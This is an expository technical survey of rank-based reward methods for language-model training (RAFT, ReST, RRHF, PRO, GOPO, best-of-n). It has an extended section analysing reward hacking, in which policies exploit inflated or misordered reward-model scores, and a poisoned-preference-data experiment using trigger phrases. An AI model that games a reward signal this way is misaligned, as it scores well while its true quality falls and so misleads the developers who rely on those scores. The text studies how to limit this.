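The single-sample runs also stopped long before reaching their targets, so the comparisons only had to push the model in a useful direction. By the rule above, accurate targets at the β of 0.0003 used in those runs would require several times 3,300 samples per prompt. A developer who intends to train close to the optimum therefore can't rely on a single sample.

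## What can be trained from the order of rewards alone?

A developer can train a policy using only the order in which the reward model ranks a set of responses, without estimating quantiles or keeping a bank of reference scores. The simplest method fine-tunes the policy on the top-ranked responses. Other methods penalise the policy when it gives a lower-ranked response a higher probability than a higher-ranked one, or set the weight on each response's gradient from its rank in the group.

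### Keeping the top fraction

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws many responses from a model, discards the weaker ones, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Suppose a developer keeps the top fraction p of the reference policy's responses to each prompt. If scores are continuous, a response survives exactly when its quantile u is above 1 − p, so the policy learns to imitate

π_p(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)/p if u(x, y) > 1 − p, and 0 otherwise.

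This is the optimal policy for a reward that is a step function of the quantile, constant above 1 − p and minus infinity below it. A finite step has almost the same effect. With p = 0.25, β = 0.1, and a reward of 1 above the step and 0 below it, the optimal policy returns a response from the lower three quarters 0.01% of the time.

Rewind-and-repeat also accepts every response above a threshold, so it and the filter have the same KL divergence and the same win rate under the training reward model. The KL divergence is log(1/p) because each accepted response becomes 1/p times as likely, and the win rate is 1 − p/2 because the accepted responses' quantiles are spread evenly between 1 − p and 1.

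For p = 0.25, the win rate is 87.5% at a KL divergence of 1.386 nats. Best-of-n reaches the same divergence at n ≈ 9.8, where its win rate would be 90.8%. The table also treats n as continuous for other values of p.

| Share kept | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate after filtering | Best-of-n win rate at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 75.0% | 81.2% |
| 25% | 1.386 | 87.5% | 90.8% |
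| 10% | 2.303 | 95.0% | 96.3% |

The filter wins less often than best-of-n at the same KL divergence because it multiplies the probabilities of all responses on the same side of the cut by the same factor. With p = 0.25, it makes responses at the 0.76 and 0.99 quantiles four times as likely and removes a response at the 0.74 quantile. Best-of-n multiplies the probabilities of responses at the 0.74, 0.76 and 0.99 quantiles by 0.69, 0.87 and 9.0, respectively. For small p, the filter loses p/2 of its comparisons and best-of-n loses about p/e, so the filter loses about 36% more often, whatever the exact value of p.

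These formulas assume a large pool of responses to each prompt. If the developer draws only four responses and keeps the top quarter, which is the single best one, the target's win rate is 80%. Keeping the top two of eight gives 83.3%, and keeping the top four of 16 gives 85.3%. Each option requires four draws per training example, but the larger pools also move the policy further from the reference.

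### RAFT keeps the best response to each prompt

In *RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning), Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) apply the filter in rounds. In each round of their dialogue experiments, they drew K responses to each of 2,048 prompts, fine-tuned the policy for two epochs on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and used the updated policy to generate responses for the next round. Each round therefore imitates best-of-K sampling from the current policy. The chance of keeping a response isn't a step function of its reward, because a mediocre response can still be kept if the other draws are worse.

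If the imitation were perfect, the rounds would compound as they do in BOND, so two rounds with K = 8 would give best-of-64. Actual training fell far short of this. The starting model, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on Anthropic's dialogues, had an average score of 0.77, and its best-of-8 responses averaged 2.48. RAFT with K = 8 typically took at least 15 rounds to converge, yet single responses from the trained policy averaged only 2.14. (The test responses used a lower sampling temperature, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.)

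With K = 32, the policy reached 2.29, compared with 2.08 for PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and 2.16 with a coefficient of 0.05. RAFT also had the lowest perplexity of the three on the dataset's preferred responses, meaning that it gave their tokens the highest probability on average. Human judges compared answers to 100 prompts and favoured RAFT over the first PPO policy by 66 to 14 and over the second by 44 to 32, with the rest tied. However, because of memory limits, Dong and colleagues trained PPO with low-rank adapters, a small set of added weights, while RAFT updated the whole model, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the advantage came from ranking.

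Dong and colleagues also expected ranking to make training less sensitive to noise. They tested this by adding random noise to the scores, in one case with an extra shift shared by all the responses to a prompt. RAFT's training changed little, while PPO learned more slowly and reached a lower true reward. The shared shift could not have affected RAFT, because it doesn't change how the responses to a prompt are ordered. The researchers also ran PPO without the usual recentring of rewards, although they say recentring typically makes PPO more stable, so the test probably overstates the difference between the two methods.

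Dong and colleagues describe a version that takes less compute, which draws one response per prompt and keeps the top 1/K of the whole batch. This compares scores across prompts, which they consider meaningless for a reward model trained on comparisons within a prompt. In the earlier example, with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on one prompt and −5, 0, 5 and 10 on the other, keeping the top quarter of all eight would leave only the 5 and the 10, so the policy would learn nothing about the first prompt.

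### ReST uses a score threshold

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine et al., 2023) filters outputs by score instead of rank. The method alternates between Grow steps, in which the policy generates many outputs for each input, and Improve steps, in which the developer fine-tunes the policy on the outputs that score above a threshold. The developer repeats the Improve step on the same data with higher thresholds, which rose from 0.7 to as high as 0.99 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

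A fixed threshold keeps a different share p(x) of the responses to each prompt, so the KL divergence, log(1/p(x)), also differs. Prompts contribute training examples in proportion to p(x), so easy prompts dominate the data, and a hard prompt may contribute nothing.

The experiments were on machine translation. On a German-to-English dataset, the average reward, out of 100, rose from 70.9 for the supervised model to 77.8 after one Grow step and four Improve steps. A second Grow step with three Improve steps raised it to 83.1. PPO reached 71.6 with about as much data as one Grow step. Human raters preferred every ReST variant to the supervised model, but they ranked the variants differently from the reward model and rated a single Grow step highest.

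Gulcehre and colleagues also tried rank filtering on the German-to-English task, keeping the outputs above a given percentile for each source sentence. Rewards rose with the percentile and levelled off above the 90th. The results were generally similar to those with a single score threshold, so discarding the scores made little difference. This may depend on the reward model, which was trained on human evaluations of translations. Its scores for different sentences were probably more comparable than those of a typical Bradley-Terry model.

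Gulcehre and colleagues call RAFT a special case of ReST whose threshold is a fixed quantile of the current samples. That description fits RAFT better when it ranks the whole batch than when it keeps the best response to each prompt.

Later versions of ReST moved further from ranking. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplifies ReST for maths and programming by using a pass/fail reward, so ranking the solutions adds no information beyond whether each one passed. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses solutions sampled from the policy to prepare data for GRPO-style training. It removes prompts whose solutions barely vary in reward or all score below a fixed threshold.

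### Losses that compare a whole list

Filtering ignores the order among the responses it discards. Several methods from 2023 use the full order in an offline loss instead. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, take k responses to a prompt from any source and calculate each one's average log-probability per token under the policy, s_i. Their loss is

Σ max(0, s_i − s_j) − log π(y_best|x), summed over all pairs in which y_i scores lower than y_j.

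The first part, the ranking loss, penalises every pair of responses that the policy ranks in the wrong order. The second part is ordinary fine-tuning on the best response. Suppose the policy gives the best, second and third responses average log-probabilities of −1.2, −1.0 and −1.5. Only the first two are in the wrong order, so the ranking loss is 0.2, whether their reward scores differ by 0.01 or by 10. Once the order is right, the ranking loss is zero and only the fine-tuning term remains.

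The RRHF loss contains no reference policy and no β, so it doesn't define how far the policy should move. In practice, the quality of the sampled responses sets the limit. The main experiments used six responses per prompt from Anthropic's dialogue data, four from the starting model and two from the dataset. Starting from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, RRHF reached an average reward of −1.03 with one way of sampling the four responses and −0.96 with another. PPO reached −1.03, and best-of-4 sampling from the starting model reached −0.97. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RRHF in effect learns to imitate best-of-n. Human judges preferred RRHF in 27 comparisons with PPO and PPO in 25, with 48 ties. RRHF's main advantage was therefore simplicity, since it needs one or two models in memory during training and PPO needs four.

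SLiC-HF, which Zhao and colleagues introduced the same year, adds a margin. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, its loss is

max(0, δ − log π(y⁺|x) + log π(y⁻|x)) − λ log π(y_target|x).

The first term widens the gap between the two log-probabilities until it reaches δ. The second, with weight λ, keeps the policy close to its supervised training by fine-tuning on a target response. Zhao and colleagues reported that the method was competitive with PPO on summaries of Reddit posts, and that it was simpler and needed less computation.

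Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), from Song and colleagues, treats the order as a series of choices. The policy should pick the best response from the whole list, then the second-best from those that remain, and so on. If the responses are numbered from best to worst, the basic ranking loss is

−Σ_{k=1}^{n−1} log [exp(s_k) / Σ_{i=k}^{n} exp(s_i)].

In the example above, the policy picks the best response from all three with probability 0.34 and the second-best from the remaining two with probability 0.62, which gives a loss of 1.56. Swapping the first two log-probabilities would put the list in the right order but lower the loss only to 1.44. PRO also fine-tunes the policy on the best response. Song and colleagues reported quality comparable to ChatGPT's on Anthropic's dialogues, and better results with longer rankings.

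| Loss | How it uses several ranked responses | When it stops separating two responses |
|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Compares every pair | When their order is right |
| SLiC-HF | Splits the ranking into pairs | When the log-probability gap reaches δ |
| PRO | Compares each response with all lower-ranked ones | Never, though the push weakens |

These methods are now mainly of historical interest. DPO, also from 2023, has largely replaced them in offline training, and *Apertus 1.5* still used it in 2026. DPO also uses only which response won, but it measures log-probabilities against a reference policy, which gives its target a defined distance from the starting model. SimPO still uses PRO's approach. With two responses, PRO's ranking loss is −log σ(s₁ − s₂), which is SimPO's loss without the scaling factor and margin.

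### GOPO replaces standardised rewards with ranks

GRPO standardises each reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, weights the gradient of the response's log-probability, so responses that score above the mean become more likely.

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO* (group ordinal policy optimization), keep the rest of GRPO but calculate the advantage from ranks. In a group of G responses, the one with rank ρ, counting from 1 for the best, gets

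A = 2 − 4(ρ − 1)/(G − 1).

The best response always gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others lie at equal intervals between them. These are the centred ranks of evolution strategies multiplied by four. Choi and colleagues give an example with five responses:

| Reward | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.71 | 2 |
| 0.1 | −0.20 | 1 |
| 0.0 | −0.26 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −0.33 | −1 |
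| −1.0 | −0.92 | −2 |

Under GRPO, one very high score pulls up the mean, so training makes the second-best response less likely, whereas GOPO makes it more likely. Choi and colleagues prefer to use the order of rewards because reward models are trained on comparisons, so their scores are more reliable for which response is better than for how much better it is.

GRPO's standardisation already cancels the offset and spread of the scores on each prompt, so GOPO changes only the shape of the distribution. Outliers also have limited influence in a small group. With eight responses, no score can have an advantage above 2.65 under GRPO, compared with 2 under GOPO. The difference matters more in large groups because GRPO's limit grows with √(G − 1), where G is the group size.

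### Does GOPO beat GRPO?

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and groups of eight responses. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, general chat and following instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged pairs of answers on five criteria, such as correctness and verbosity, and the majority decided the winner. The next table shows GOPO's published win rates against GRPO, averaged over three sampling temperatures.

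| Model and task | All checkpoints | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, summaries | 55% | 56% |
| 4B, summaries | 53% | 51% |
| 8B, summaries | 57% | 56% |
| 1.7B, chat | 51% | 52% |
| 4B, chat | 53% | 54% |
| 8B, chat | 53% | 57% |

GOPO was usually ahead by a small margin, but it lost some comparisons, with win rates as low as 46%. On the instruction-following benchmark, the best checkpoints of the two methods all scored between about 77.9% and 78.5%, a difference of three or four of the 571 test prompts.

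GOPO's clearest advantage was speed. It typically reached GRPO's final validation reward in about half the training steps. However, it also moved away from the reference policy about twice as fast. These are the steps at which GOPO matched GRPO's final values on the summaries:

| Model | Total steps | Matched GRPO's final reward | Matched GRPO's final KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 500 | Step 250 | Step 275 |
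| 4B | 250 | Step 125 | Step 125 |
| 8B | 200 | Step 100 | Step 100 |

At equal KL divergence, GOPO and GRPO had nearly the same reward. GPT-5 also judged their summaries to be about equally good when the rewards were equal. When GOPO's policy had just matched GRPO's final reward, it won 50% to 52% of comparisons with GRPO's final policy. On this task, GOPO seems to have raised the reward faster than GRPO, with much the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

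Larger gradients may explain part of the speed. The average squared advantage is 1 under GRPO and 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)) under GOPO, or 1.71 for groups of eight, so GOPO's advantages are typically about 1.31 times as large. Multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1.31 would have the same effect as raising its learning rate by that factor and dividing β by it. Choi and colleagues prove that ranking makes the gradients larger and connect this to the faster rise in KL divergence. They don't report a GRPO run with rescaled advantages, which would show how much of the benefit came from the ranks.

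Choi and colleagues propose GOPO only for rewards that a program can't verify, such as those for summaries and chat. Their formula gives every response a different rank, which makes little sense when a reward is pass or fail. If all eight answers to a maths problem were correct, GOPO would still make some of them less likely. Giving tied answers their average rank would fix this, but ranking would then add nothing for pass-or-fail rewards. The advantages would equal the raw rewards minus their mean, times a constant, which is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

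Order can still be useful when several programs check the same response. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) trains on a partial order, in which some pairs of responses have no defined winner. For example, one program might favour the first response and another the second. The method, POLPO, increases the probability of the partial order, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete rankings that agree with it, so it doesn't have to combine the verdicts into one score. The paper contrasts this with Listwise Policy Optimization, which also works on a group of responses but builds its targets from numerical rewards.

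### Group ranks and reference ranks

Ranks within a group of the policy's own responses don't saturate the way ranks against reference responses do. GOPO assigns any eight of the policy's responses values ranging from 2 to −2, however good the policy becomes, and it needs no reference responses.

However, group ranks average zero in every group, whether the policy is improving or getting worse, so a developer who trains on them has to measure progress separately.

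Group ranks can also magnify trivial differences. If two responses differ in score by 0.01, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the better one a 50.2% chance of being preferred. If all eight scores in a group are within 0.01 of each other, GOPO still pushes the top response up and the bottom one down at full strength. GRPO has much the same problem, because it divides by a very small standard deviation. Choi and colleagues consider the amplification an advantage because they assume that small differences in order are reliable, whereas *ReST-RL* discards such prompts. Reference ranks would give the eight responses almost the same reward if the reference policy's scores were more widely spread.

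The two kinds of rank also lead to different policies. For a fair comparison, suppose both run from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1. Training on exact reference ranks leads to a win rate of 90% over the reference policy, at 1.3 nats. Training on group ranks can settle only when β times each response's log-ratio to the reference policy equals its rank among the policy's own responses, plus a constant. This is the same equilibrium that WIND looks for. Writing b for 1/β, the condition gives a density over reference quantiles of

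f(u) = 1/(a − bu), with a = b/(1 − e^(−b)).

This policy also wins 90% of comparisons with the reference policy, but its KL divergence is 2.7 nats. It takes 54% of its responses from the top 1% of the reference distribution and 7% from the bottom half, compared with 10% and 0.7% for the policy trained on reference ranks. A response at the 0.999 quantile has almost the same reference rank as one at 0.99, but it can have a much higher group rank when most of the policy's other responses are also excellent. The same β therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference with group ranks, so a developer who switches from reference ranks would need to set β again.

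## Does ranking rewards prevent reward hacking?

Ranking rewards prevents one kind of reward hacking and limits another. A reward model can place a response in the correct order but score it far too high, or it can score a bad response above good ones. Ranking removes the first error because ranks depend only on the order of the scores. It keeps the second error but limits how strongly that error can affect training.

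### An inflated score and a wrong order

Suppose the reference policy gives five equally likely responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 60. The last response is a hack, perhaps because it contains a phrase that the reward model greatly overrates. The quantile rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. (Giving ties half credit would lower each by 0.1 and lead to the same policy.) The optimal policies are:

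| Score | Raw, β = 1 | Raw, β = 20 | Raw, β = 25 | Quantile, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | 4.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| 2 | practically 0 | 4.5% | 7.0% | 3.2% |
| 3 | practically 0 | 4.7% | 7.3% | 8.6% |
| 4 | practically 0 | 5.0% | 7.6% | 23.4% |
| 60 (hack) | practically 100% | 81.6% | 71.4% | 63.6% |

Raising β from 1 to 20 still leaves the hack with 82% of the probability and barely separates the other four responses. The last two columns are the fairest comparison, because both policies are 0.61 nats from the reference. Ranking lowers the hack's share from 71% to 64% and triples the share of the second-ranked response.

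Training helps if the reward model has only inflated the best response's score, but hurts if it has ranked the worst response highest. Suppose the first four responses are really worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the last one is worth 5, average quality rises from 3.0 under the reference policy to 4.5 with quantile rewards and 4.3 with raw scores at β = 25. If the last one is worth 0, average quality falls from 2.0 to 1.3 with quantile rewards and 0.7 with raw scores. Ranking reduces the damage, but the developer would still have done better not to train on this prompt. Ranking also protects much less when β is smaller. At β = 0.05, the quantile policy returns the last response 98% of the time.

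An inflated score also raises the average, which is 14 here. The first policy-gradient updates on raw scores therefore push the response scoring 4 down almost as hard as the worst response, whereas updates on quantile rewards push it up.

### Rare hacks

The reference policy in this example hacks a fifth of the time, but ranking protects much better against rare hacks. Suppose one reference response in 1,000 is a hack that outscores everything else. The optimal policy for quantile rewards makes no response more than about 1/β times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so at β = 0.1 the hack's share rises only from 0.1% to 1.0%, at a KL divergence of 1.3 nats. If the hack's raw score is so high that the differences among other scores are negligible, a policy trained on raw scores to the same KL divergence returns the hack 27% of the time.

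The protection against reward hacking comes from ranking responses against a fixed reference policy, which gives the hack and the best honest answers almost the same quantile. Ranking within a group of the current policy's own responses still separates the hack from those answers, and at β = 0.1 it leads to a policy that hacks 31% of the time. With reference ranks, the policy would hack only 4% of the time, even at the same KL divergence.

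Lowering β steadily weakens the limit. With reference ranks, the hack's share is 9.5% at β = 0.01 and 63% at β = 0.001.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The argument for ranking is strongest when reward errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. In that case, a KL penalty alone may not prevent a policy from reaching an enormous average score without any improvement in quality.

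For example, suppose the probability that a reference response scores above t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1. The average score is 1.5. One response in a trillion scores above 10,000, and those responses average 15,000. Now take a policy that gives one of these extreme responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average score is about 150, yet its KL divergence is only

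0.01 · log(0.01/10⁻¹²) + 0.99 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.22 nats.

If the extreme scores are all errors, the policy has multiplied its reward by 100 without improving its answers. A policy that chooses still rarer responses, and gives them less often, can raise the average score without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Kwa and colleagues call this failure "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. By comparison, if scores followed a normal distribution, no policy with a KL divergence of at most 0.22 nats could raise the average by more than 0.66 standard deviations.

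Calibrated rewards remove the incentive to push a small share of responses to extreme scores. Moving 1% of responses to the top of the scale raises the win rate only from 50% to 50.5%. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty for this is 0.022, more than four times the gain of 0.005.

Ranking prevents a few enormous scores from dominating the objective, but it doesn't correct the order of the scores, which heavy-tailed errors also damage. If quality and error are independent and only the error has a heavy tail, most of the very highest scores come from large errors. As selection on rank gets stricter, average quality eventually falls back to the reference level. If the errors are normally distributed instead, a higher score always indicates higher expected quality.

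### Best-of-n uses only ranks and still overoptimises

Best-of-n directly tests whether ranking is enough, because it never uses the size of a score. Suppose the worst 1% of reference responses are hacks that the reward model ranks above all the others, and that it makes no other ranking mistakes. It still orders about 98% of pairs of reference responses correctly, since it errs only when exactly one of the two is a hack.

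Best-of-n returns a hack if any of the n draws is one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Otherwise it returns the best of n honest responses.

| n | Win rate under the reward model | Chance of returning a hack | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 3.9% | 77.1% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 8.6% | 82.4% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 14.9% | 80.3% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 47.4% | 52.0% |
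| 256 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 8.1% |

Measured by the reward model, quality improves steadily as the number of draws n grows, but the true win rate peaks at around n = 9 and then falls sharply. The best n is roughly one over the square root of the hack rate, so making hacks 100 times rarer would allow only about ten times as many draws before the true win rate starts to fall.

Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an n will eventually cause overoptimisation. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes the same pattern, in which a large n leads the procedure to select high-scoring but low-quality responses. Both papers cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) on this problem.

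### BOND's conjecture

Sessa and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that the reward that best-of-n implicitly optimises is more robust to reward hacking than a raw score, because it depends only on rank and because the logarithm in it penalises bad responses more than it favours excellent ones.

The first reason holds for inflated scores but not for a wrong order, as the table shows. The second adds a little protection against hacks at the top. At 0.636 nats, best-of-4 makes the top response four times as likely, while the optimal policy for the plain quantile makes it five times as likely. With the 1% hack rate above, best-of-4 has a true win rate of 77.1%, against 76.6% for the plain quantile, even though the plain quantile wins slightly more often under the reward model.

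The logarithm makes the opposite kind of error worse. If the reward model wrongly ranks a good response near the bottom, perhaps because its style is unusual, training on log u almost eliminates that response.

The BOND experiments don't test the conjecture, because they appear to measure success with the training reward model. A policy that exploited that model more would also have scored higher.

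### Responses unlike anything in the reference samples

During reinforcement learning, the policy can discover responses that the reference policy would practically never give, and calibration offers no direct check on them. If the reward model scores a strange response above all the reference samples, its estimated quantile is 1, the same as for an outstanding answer. Ranking also removes a warning sign, because the quantile doesn't show that the response had a suspicious raw score of, say, 60 when the reference samples scored 1 to 4.

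The KL penalty has to protect against reward hacking here, and bounded rewards make it more effective. A policy that always gave one particular response would incur a penalty of β times the log-ratio of its new probability to its reference probability. Moving from the reference policy's average quantile to the top gains at most 0.5, so the penalized reward can increase only if the log-ratio is below 0.5/β. At β = 0.1, this limit is 5 nats, which rules out almost any single long response because its reference probability is tiny. With raw scores at β = 1, a hack that scores 46 points above average, as in the first example, would increase the penalized reward at any log-ratio below 46 nats.

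This protection disappears at very small β. QRPO's best models on one chat dataset used β = 0.0003, where the threshold would be about 1,700 nats. Methods that use ranks without a penalty for leaving the reference policy have no such threshold, and depend on early stopping or the quality of their training samples.

### What a pairwise error rate guarantees

Sriraman and Block analyse how much an imperfect reward model can cost. They assume that a true reward r* exists, and they measure the learned model r̂ by how often the two disagree about which of two reference responses is better. This pairwise error is

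ε = E[|φ_r̂(y, y′) − φ_r*(y, y′)|], with y and y′ drawn from π_ref,

where φ is 1 if y scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 if it scores lower. With the 1% hack rate above, ε = 2 · 0.01 · 0.99, or about 0.02. Like the quantile, this measure doesn't change when an increasing function transforms the scores.

A simple inequality connects ε to reward hacking. Suppose a policy makes no response more than K times as likely as the reference policy does. Averaging the disagreements over the policy's responses instead of the reference policy's can then increase them at most K-fold, so

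|win rate under r̂ − win rate under r*| ≤ K · ε.

For best-of-n, K is at most n, so with n = 9 and ε = 0.02, the true win rate can be at most 18 points below the 90% measured with the reward model. The actual loss in the example was 7.6 points.

The inequality is also a good theoretical argument for quantile rewards. Their optimal policy has K of about 1/β, however the reward model's scores are distributed. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the true win rate is therefore at least 70%, and in the example it is 81.5%. Raw scores put no such limit on K for a given β, because the largest increase in probability depends on how far apart the scores are. Ranks within a group do limit K, but at β = 0.1 the limit is about 2,200 instead of 10.

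These guarantees need a very accurate reward model. If ε were 0.2, n · ε would reach 1 at n = 5, and the inequality would be vacuous. The guarantees also assume exact quantiles and a policy that has reached its optimum.

### Is best-of-n the right way to use an imperfect reward model?

A small gap between the two win rates isn't enough, since a policy that never changes has no gap. Sriraman and Block therefore also ask how far best-of-n falls short of some better policy π*. This shortfall is the regret, measured in true win rate over the reference policy. It depends on how much of π* the reference policy can supply, which they measure by

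E_M(π* ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π_ref}[max(0, π*(y)/π_ref(y) − M)].

This is the share of π*'s probability that exceeds M times the reference probability. A policy that answers only from the truly best tenth of reference responses makes them ten times as likely, so E₅ is 0.5 and E₁₀ is zero. Up to a constant factor, the regret of best-of-n is at most

n · ε · log(1/ε) + E_{n/log(1/ε)}(π* ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the cost of hacking, which grows with n. The second is the cost of drawing too few responses, which shrinks with n. The proof has three steps:

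1. Replace π* with a similar policy that makes no response more than M times as likely as before. This costs at most E_M in win rate, and switching from the true reward to the learned one costs at most M · ε.
2. Imitate the capped policy by accepting or rejecting n reference draws, which fails with a probability of roughly exp(−n/M). Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of the same n draws, so under the learned reward it does at least as well.
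3. Switch back to the true reward for best-of-n, which costs at most n · ε.

Setting M to n/log(1/ε) gives the bound.

Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound. For any method of choosing among reference samples, some policy π* and some rewards with a pairwise error of at most ε make the regret at least a constant times the smallest possible value of M · ε + E_M. They call best-of-n optimal because, with a well-chosen n, it comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound. This is a worst-case result, so another method may still do better on a particular problem. The developer also has to find the right n without knowing ε, which in practice requires some measure of quality other than the reward model.

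This conclusion is more favourable to best-of-n than that of Huang and colleagues in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). According to Sriraman and Block, Huang and colleagues assumed a small mean squared error in the reward and tried to maximise the average true reward. Under those assumptions, best-of-n is suboptimal, and a more pessimistic method does better by penalising responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. For pass/fail rewards, the win rate is a rescaled pass rate, so best-of-n is optimal in both analyses when n is well chosen. Sriraman and Block note that well-tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed the pessimistic method in practice, either in quality or in the number of samples needed.

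The analyses differ because very rare responses can greatly change an average but not a win rate. Suppose one reference response in 1,000 does 10,000 units of harm and the reward model ranks it first. Best-of-4 returns it about 0.4% of the time, so the average harm rises from 10 units to 40, but the win rate falls by less than half a percentage point. Sriraman and Block prove that the average true reward can be poor even when the pairwise error is small. Their results are therefore reassuring about how often answers improve, but not about rare disasters.

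### Choosing at random from the top fraction

The same paper proposes a variant whose performance doesn't decline as n grows. The developer draws n responses, keeps the top 1/M by score, and returns one of them at random. For large n, this gives the distribution that rejection-sampling fine-tuning imitates when it keeps a fixed top fraction. Sriraman and Block derive it by maximising the average learned reward minus a penalty proportional to E_M. Up to a constant factor, its regret is at most

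E_M(π* ‖ π_ref) + M · ε + 1/n.

The number of draws n no longer multiplies the error, because the variant never raises a response's probability by much more than a factor of M, however many draws the developer takes. Sriraman and Block say that this provably eliminates reward hacking, but the term M · ε remains. With the 1% hack rate and unlimited draws, the variant returns a hack 7% of the time when M = 7 and almost every time when M = 100.

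Still, the top-fraction filter has a true win rate of 86.9% at M = 7 in this example, compared with 82.4% for best-of-n at its best. At the same KL divergence as best-of-9 (1.31 nats), its true win rate is 83.8%. When wins are decided by the reward model's scores, the filter does worse than best-of-n at equal KL divergence. The order reverses for true win rate here because the reward model's errors are at the very top of the ranking, where best-of-n concentrates its choices. If the top of the ranking were reliable, best-of-n would be the better choice.

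Sriraman and Block also compare the variant with the pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues. They construct cases in which the pessimistic method has many times the variant's win-rate regret, even when both methods use their best settings. Like the lower bound, these cases show that such a gap is possible but not how often it occurs.

The guarantees weaken when the opponent isn't the reference policy. If a benchmark compares answers with another model's, and that model gives some responses up to L times as often as the reference policy does, the harm from reward errors grows by a factor of L. L can be enormous for long answers, because a ratio of 1.1 per token compounds to nearly 200 million over 200 tokens.

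### InfAlign's poisoned-data test

Balashankar and colleagues report an experiment that appears to show directly that calibration reduces reward hacking. They altered Anthropic's preference data so that a fixed phrase predicted the human choice. The preferred responses began with "Sorry, I can't help you with that" in the harmlessness data and "Sure" in the helpfulness data. A reward model trained on this data can do well by detecting the phrase and ignoring the rest of the response.

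In the test, the phrases were on the dispreferred responses instead, so a model that relied on the phrases would pick the wrong response. The calibrated reward models stayed more accurate than the uncalibrated ones.

Per-prompt calibration can't explain this result. Accuracy on pairs depends only on which response scores higher, and calibration never reverses that order. If the poisoned model scores a bad response beginning with "Sure" at 2.1 and a good response at 1.4, their calibrated rewards might be 0.9 and 0.7, and the bad response still scores higher. Calibration with a finite set of reference samples can create ties, which would move accuracy towards 50%. That would raise accuracy if the poisoned model was wrong more often than right, but it wouldn't mean the model had stopped relying on the phrase.

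The explanation must lie in how the models were trained. Balashankar and colleagues note that the calibration in this test differs from the method in their main experiments and uses a pointwise loss, which is computed on individual responses instead of pairs. This might well change what a model learns. When every preferred response carries the phrase, a model can satisfy a pairwise loss just by scoring responses with the phrase higher. If a pointwise loss sets different targets for those responses, the model can't fit them using the phrase alone and has to use other features too.

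The test therefore suggests that some ways of training a reward model make it rely less on a spurious cue. It doesn't show that ranking an existing reward model's scores has this effect. It also measures reward model accuracy and involves no policy, so it can't show whether a policy trained on calibrated rewards would hack less.

### Raw and ranked rewards under a separate judge

A convincing experiment would train two copies of a policy with the same algorithm, one on raw rewards and one on ranked rewards, and compare them at equal KL divergence. Training would continue until an independent judge found that the copy trained on raw rewards was getting worse. If ranking protects against hacking, the copy trained on ranked rewards should keep improving for longer.

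Balashankar and colleagues come fairly close. They trained policies with PPO on uncalibrated and calibrated rewards and compared them across a range of KL divergences. On the helpfulness data, calibration raised the best-of-4 win rate by 8–12% over the uncalibrated model. On the harmlessness data, it raised the worst-of-n win rate by 4–9%. (The smaller gains quoted earlier for InfAlign were over the strongest baseline.)

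The calibration in these runs was simpler than a full ranking. For scores between 0 and 1, it raised each score to a power chosen so that the median reference score on the prompt became 0.5:

û(x, y) = r(x, y)^k, with k = log 0.5 / log r_median(x).

Fixing only the median score for each prompt makes prompts more comparable, but it doesn't make the scores uniform. Fixing two or more quantiles improved the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, though ten quantiles added little over two. Estimating the median from 100 reference samples worked better than using seven or fewer. With only a few samples, the advantage over uncalibrated rewards appeared mainly at higher KL divergences.

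Delayed hacking would explain that last result, since hacking gets worse as the policy moves away from the reference. A simpler explanation is that raw scores spread the KL divergence unevenly over prompts, so the policy may change too much on some prompts and hardly at all on others. Calibration would correct this even if the reward model had no exploitable errors.

The judge, PaLM-2 M, was also not fully independent of the reward model that guided training, because both learned from the same preference datasets. If the people who labelled the data tended to favour long or confident answers, both models could have learned to rate such answers higher. A policy that exploited this shared bias would then get better ratings from the judge as well.

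The comparisons of variational best-of-n and RAFT with PPO can't settle the question either, because the methods differed in more than the form of the reward.

The comparison between GOPO and GRPO changes little except the form of the reward, and the judge, GPT-5, was not used in training. At equal reward, GPT-5 rated the two methods' summaries about equally good. If ranks had reduced hacking, GOPO's summaries should have been better. This was a weak test, however, because GRPO's standardisation already limits the influence of any single score in a small group. GOPO also ranks responses within a group, so it lacks the protection against rare hacks that a fixed reference policy gives.

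## What is lost when reward magnitudes are dropped?

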